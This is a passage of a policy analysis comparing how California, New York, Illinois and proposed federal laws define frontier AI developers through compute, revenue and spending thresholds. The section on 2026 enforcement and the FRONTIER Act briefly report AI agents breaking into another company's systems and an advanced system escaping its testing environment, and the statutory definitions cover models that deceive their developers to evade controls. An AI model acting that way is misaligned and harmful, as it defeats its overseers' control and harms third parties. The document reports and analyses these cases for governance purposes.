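| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules |

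The report mainly advises choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. A threshold based on number of employees can spare companies that lack the staff to comply, but it doesn't identify models that help hackers. A test of hacking ability can do that, but it is little help in identifying models that so many businesses depend on that a failure would spread. Gary Marcus's 2023 proposal to review systems offered to 100 million people used a threshold based on how many people a system reaches.

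Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also recommend a way to update thresholds, including replacing the measure itself if it stops working. Their own examples show how quickly that can happen. They count DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model, but the compute threshold that California adopted three months later would not have covered it, because R1 was built on a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations.

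### Regulating the company

Three weeks after the California report, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, which uses the first kind of threshold in the table. Rules for frontier AI would apply to large developers rather than to individual models, with spending on AI research as one possible test. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms produced frontier systems.

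One weakness they see in compute thresholds is the difficulty of deciding what to count. If one model writes the training data for another, for example, a legislature has to decide whether to count the first model's compute toward the second model's total. States could decide this differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. A company's spending is also hard to define, but legislators have more experience with money than with training methods, and the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

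They also point out that some dangers do not belong to any single model:

- A foreign government steals a secret training method and uses it to build its own model.
- An employee sabotages the systems that a company uses to check its models for deception.
- Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, work together as one powerful system.
- A company uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, together with other software and staff that add to the risk.

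A rule based only on the properties of large models would miss much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a management failure can make a safe product risky overnight. American law regulates many banks and insurers based on features of the company, such as its size, but regulates drugs one at a time.

Another advantage of a spending threshold is that a developer can't avoid the law by not testing its models. It could if the law applied only once a model had shown a dangerous ability.

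A spending threshold can also misclassify developers. It would exempt a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, until the team's budget grew, and a criminal group that modified a downloaded model. It would cover a company that spent $2 billion on mediocre models. Companies would also have to separate frontier research from ordinary software work in their accounts, which gives them some room to keep the total low. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company size to be the only basis for AI law, and they leave narrow systems, such as facial recognition, to other rules.

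### SB 53

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. On July 9, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding disclosure rules based on the working group's advice. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of federal legislation.

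The law combines a test of the model with a test of the company. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains these definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute.
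- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A laboratory with no sales would count as large if Google owned it, but probably not if Google held only a small stake that gave it no control.

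The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting this later work, but its share of the total has grown since reasoning models appeared. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, so it leaves Ball and Ramakrishnan's question open. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute the startup itself used.

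Danger determines what covered companies have to manage, but not which companies are covered. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list is similar to the one in the executive order.

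| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Also summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety policy | None | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Use inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
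| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Also make none about following the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not retaliate against them | Also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company |

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages its internal use of models. SB 1047 would have made a company liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 lets the state penalize a company for not following the framework it wrote.

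Many of these duties began as voluntary promises. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks as an industry practice, and it wanted to make the reporting consistent. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. This answers only part of Newsom's argument about small models, because the law does not cover them now and the duties that would apply to them are still undecided.

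#### A frontier developer with little revenue

Suppose that in 2026 a startup trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The startup had revenue of $90 million in 2025, and no larger company controls it. It became a frontier developer when it began the training run, because it intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

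When the startup releases the model, it must publish its website address, contact details, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The startup must also report critical safety incidents, and it cannot lie about catastrophic risk or punish an employee for disclosing such a risk. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment, even though its model might be as capable as one from a company with far more revenue.

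The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. If the startup published nothing, it would be breaking the law without facing that penalty. The rules against retaliation are stronger because an employee can sue and recover legal fees. If the startup's revenue rose to $600 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer in 2027 and owe the full set of duties.

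The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but this startup is small and at the frontier. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of a leading open-weight model, is a real company of about that size. Even if it had used more than 10^26 operations and California could enforce the law against it, its own 2025 revenue of $105 million would have put it in the lower tier.

Three made-up companies show how much depends on the choice of test:

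| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with no sales spends $1.5 billion a year on research and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, costing $200 million in compute | Covered | Lower tier | Covered |
| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue spends $300 million a year on AI and trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, costing $80 million in compute | Not covered | Upper tier | Not covered |
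| A small developer with $100 million in revenue spends $200 million a year and trains a strong model with 3 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue is a reasonable test of which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. It is less useful for finding the companies most likely to build something dangerous, since investors can fund years of research before a developer sells anything. A spending test would cover the lab in the first row. A test that put a developer in the upper tier for either high revenue or high spending would cover both the lab and the retailer, but none of these tests covers the small, efficient developer.

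Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a different worry, that companies might stay just under 10^26 operations or organize themselves to avoid the revenue limit. Avoiding the revenue limit seems unlikely to be common, because the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin, and few companies would turn down sales to avoid publishing a safety policy.

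### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original version applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The lab in the table that had no sales would have had to meet all of that version's requirements.

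Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to its broad duties, which she said it imposed "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this narrowed the group of large developers and might make it easier for companies to comply in both states.

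The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer are the same as California's, but the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in several other ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
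| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years and share the cost of oversight |
| Public list of large developers | Not required | Required, for those that have filed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act |
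| New reporting rules | Need a new law | The state's Department of Financial Services can add some |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles the registry that Toner and Fist described in 2023, although New York's statement covers the company and its owners, not its models. The requirement is weaker than a license, since the act does not require the department to judge whether a model is safe. The department's power to add reporting requirements may matter more over time, because it lets New York adapt without waiting for the legislature.

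Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check each company's claims against a standard that the company largely sets itself.

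### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 does not require California to name the companies it covers, and training compute is often secret, so outsiders cannot easily list which companies must produce which documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety policies and expanded them by summer 2026, but a published policy does not necessarily meet all ten of California's requirements. For individual models, the law accepts a system card in place of a separate report, so companies that already published detailed cards had little new to write.

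The best-known test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That reading is plausible, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer therefore does not always have to tell the state when its AI system breaks into another company.

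Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have approved the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have been more likely to cover the break-in, because it would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. California chose a narrower definition, which spares officials from reading reports of every minor failure. The California report had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports came in, but a definition that excludes most near misses gives the state few reports to learn from.

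The advocacy group ARI makes a broader objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, pointing out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both positions are consistent with the law's main purpose of giving the government evidence for later decisions. ARI's criticism is stronger now than it would have been in 2023, because some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical.

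*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make. Some of its writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, a sign that the pool of experts is small.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can usually estimate its training compute in advance, but that figure is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easy to check if the company has public accounts. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to enact any new threshold.

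## 2023 to 2026: Congress tries to define the frontier in federal law

Members of Congress have proposed laws on frontier models since 2023, but none has passed. The first proposals would have required a license. The leading bill of 2026 would instead require reports from every frontier developer and outside audits of those that spend the most.

### Early Senate proposals

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing with Altman, published a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

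The framework gave GPT-4 as an example but set no threshold. Including GPT-4 made it stricter than other proposals that year, because Altman did not want existing models to need licenses and the July pledges exempted GPT-4. The framework also shared the pause letter's weakness, since each year more models would have been as sophisticated as GPT-4.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower framework on "extreme risks", by which they meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. Developers would need a license before releasing a model, and the type of license would determine how widely they could share it. A developer might be free to publish the weights of a low-risk model but have to limit a riskier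 one to vetted customers.

The four senators had taken the threshold from the October 2023 executive order, and no known model exceeded it at the time. They introduced a bill based on their framework in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on September 29, 2025, the day California's SB 53 became law. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. Congress has not passed it.

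### The Trump administration's policy

After revoking Biden's order in January 2025, the Trump administration mainly tried to reduce regulation, but it kept treating frontier models as a possible security problem. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. Developers took part voluntarily.

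The administration also opposed state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress had already rejected a broader measure in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

Officials became more worried about the models themselves in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its cyber abilities. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the administration had dismissed such concerns for months, but that senior officials now considered even mandatory licensing before release. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up a voluntary program led by the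 National Security Agency to test frontier models for offensive cyber ability before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan write in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that developers can submit a model for a 30-day review.

Within two weeks, the administration went well beyond voluntary testing. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. According to FGS Global's *AI policy newsletter* (2026), the government cited a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic disputed its severity and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The models were still offline in late June, though a later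 version, Claude Fable 5.2, was on the market by November. The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI describes the request as part of a "de facto" licensing scheme.

Officials imposed these restrictions on particular models because of what they had learned about them, not because the models met any definition of a frontier model. That let officials respond to an actual danger, whatever the model's training compute, but no company could know beforehand whether its own model would be restricted. Bullock also objects that the government relied on powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He thinks Congress should write a law for such cases, whether or not the restriction on Fable 5 was justified.

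### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. They wanted comments before introducing it as a bill. Much of it dealt with jobs, education and research, but the first part contained rules for frontier developers.

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) are close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. Unlike California, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory with no sales would have been exempt from every duty, however large its models were.

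CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and every large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

Bullock thinks this system could work better than audits under state law. In Illinois, AI companies will pay auditors who need no license, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency could set standards for auditors and revoke their licenses. He also thinks the government needs to start building expertise, because it cannot do so quickly in an emergency. But he saw a serious gap in the system, which required a company to hire an auditor and give it access but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safety measures inadequate.

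In return for these rules, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Courts had never interpreted that phrase in such a law. Bullock thought the draft would probably block more than the three states' frontier laws, so he judged it harmful overall. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

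### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It dropped the sections on jobs and education and kept the 10^26 threshold. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

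The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and must both be met:

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
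| Main duties | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have an outsider audit compliance every year, register with the government, and report risks from internal use | Also keep a licensed auditor, which judges whether safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months |

Spending matters much more in the bill than in the state laws, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended. Their sample clause used $1 billion in a single year, while the bill's middle tier requires an average of about $333 million a year. A company with high revenue but little AI spending stays in the lowest tier. So does a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. The second result is harder to defend, because such a laboratory may have a model as dangerous as a market leader's.

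A large developer's yearly audit determines whether the company kept its own promises, as in Illinois, while a very large developer's licensed auditor must judge whether those promises are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

That standard is reasonable in principle but very hard to apply. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The two are equal when:

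probability of disaster = $20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2%

The model passes if the probability of disaster is 1% and fails if it is 3%, but nobody can reliably tell those probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The standard also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

The bill partly closes the gap that Bullock noticed. A company must answer its auditor's recommendations in writing within 14 days. The auditor then gives the company an opinion on whether the planned changes are adequate, and the company must include that opinion in a report to the government. But nothing in the auditing section clearly requires the company to make the changes. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

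The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. "Loss of control" of a model counts even when nobody is hurt, so a case like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

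The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. This official could use regulations to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and would have to review them at least every two years.

This conflicts with the bill's instructions. The under secretary is supposed to set thresholds that include the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If someone trained a model with dangerous cyber abilities using 5 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary could not bring it under the law, and Congress would have to act.

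Allowing the regulator to raise the threshold but not lower it protects small companies from having the regulator keep widening its authority. It also suits a relative definition, which has to rise as the field advances. However, the bill's stated purpose is based on risk.

#### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as California's law does. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

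Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the model's answers. It would therefore cover distillation, which the compute threshold does not. But the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, so it would do little to stop strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

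The bill would bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export restriction on Fable 5 might therefore have been illegal under the bill, if such a risk was the government's reason for it. A president could still try to give a different reason, such as preventing foreign access to American technology. The bill differs from a licensing requirement because a company could release a model without asking permission, and the government would have to show why the company should stop.

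#### State laws

The bill would block state rules that put new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

This is closer to the exchange Bullock had called reasonable, with federal rules replacing state rules on the same subjects. But unlike the June draft's ban, it has no end date. It is unclear whether a state could regulate smaller models. The clause on incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, while the clauses on disclosure and audits depend on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only for frontier models. If courts read all three clauses broadly, neither a state nor the under secretary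 could extend such rules to a dangerous model below 10^26.

### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic followed on June 10. Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover developers that met both of these tests:

- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

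Anthropic wanted independent testers to evaluate such companies' models and the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. It also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it replaced them with a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft drew objections from two sides.

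#### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St. quoted him in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The outlet's own summary, that the bill would reach start-ups "far below that scale", goes further than the words it quotes, and a 10²⁵ threshold cannot cover a model trained with less compute.

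Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier in the relative sense. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, they had reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, about 300 times Anthropic's threshold and 30 times the FRONTIER Act's.

A start-up could also afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Such a run cost about $7 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the run would have cost a little over $3 million by late 2026.

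The company test answers most of the objection if the draft has the same two tests as the June proposal. A start-up that spends $3 million on a training run, earns $60 million a year and has a research budget of $100 million would have no obligations. Sacks's "eventually" is still partly justified, because a successful start-up can pass $500 million in revenue within a few years, and ordinary AI products may come to depend on models above 10^25. By then the start-up could afford an audit, though it probably wouldn't be a frontier company in his sense.

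#### The case for a lower threshold

Anthropic noted that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. On that assumption, a threshold of 10^25 in 2026 would cover roughly the same abilities as the executive order's threshold did when Biden signed it, while keeping the threshold at 10^26 would exempt increasingly capable models.

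Sacks therefore used "frontier" to mean the companies that were ahead, while Anthropic used it to mean the models that could be dangerous. Toner and Fist had described both definitions in 2023. No numerical threshold can satisfy both of them for long.

A company test also makes the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP less important. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the lower threshold would add few companies. It would mostly add smaller models from companies already covered, which could be worthwhile because a small model from a leading company can be very capable. Even the lower threshold would miss a model like DeepSeek-V3.

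Four made-up companies show how the tests work together. The last column uses the European Union's threshold, on the assumption that each company sells its model there.

| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with no sales spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
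| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, spends $300 million a year on AI and trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Large developer | Lowest tier | Not covered | Covered |
| A start-up with $60 million in revenue spends $100 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| An efficient developer with $100 million in revenue spends $200 million a year and trains a strong model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

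#### Objections from safety advocates

Safety advocates mostly objected to the draft's requirements rather than its threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and Commerce could never set standards for them. To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

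The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said this would probably make it harder to block a frontier model than it is under existing law.

Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the government had singled it out. The restriction on Fable 5 gives companies good reason to want a judge involved before officials shut down a product. The FRONTIER Act gives companies a hearing and later access to a court, but lets the government act first. That is better if a model could cause a disaster within days, but riskier if officials misuse their power. Hashim did credit the Anthropic draft with better rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research.

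Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Public counts of models above a compute threshold depend on estimates, because developers rarely disclose training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. The first was GPT-4, and companies announced about two a month during 2024. Far fewer had passed 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of the first that Epoch AI believed had done so.

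*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Growth from about 30 models to 165 in three and a half years is more than 60% a year. The paper also projects that each year will add more models than the year before. By 2028, the 10^26 threshold would cover more than twice as many models as the 10^25 threshold did in mid-2025. Choosing the higher threshold therefore delays the category's growth by a few years but does not prevent it.

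A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the same paper forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a company would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they usually keep secret. A regulator could publish an updated threshold every year, but older models would drop out even if they were still dangerous. Tests of company size keep the number of covered companies small without dropping older models, but they exempt small developers of dangerous models.

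The European Union has used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since August 2025. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply regardless of revenue. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. The American under secretary would not be able to lower the threshold or add an individual dangerous model.

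American companies that sell in Europe already face the lower threshold, so adopting it in the United States would cost them less than it seems. The change would have a larger effect on a start-up that sells only in the United States, unless a company test exempted the start-up.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework of 2023 never became a licensing law, and the bill based on the 2024 framework had expired. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, though the FRONTIER Act included a revised version of its frontier rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September 9. Anthropic's draft had no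 bill number, and the company had promised to rewrite part of it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.
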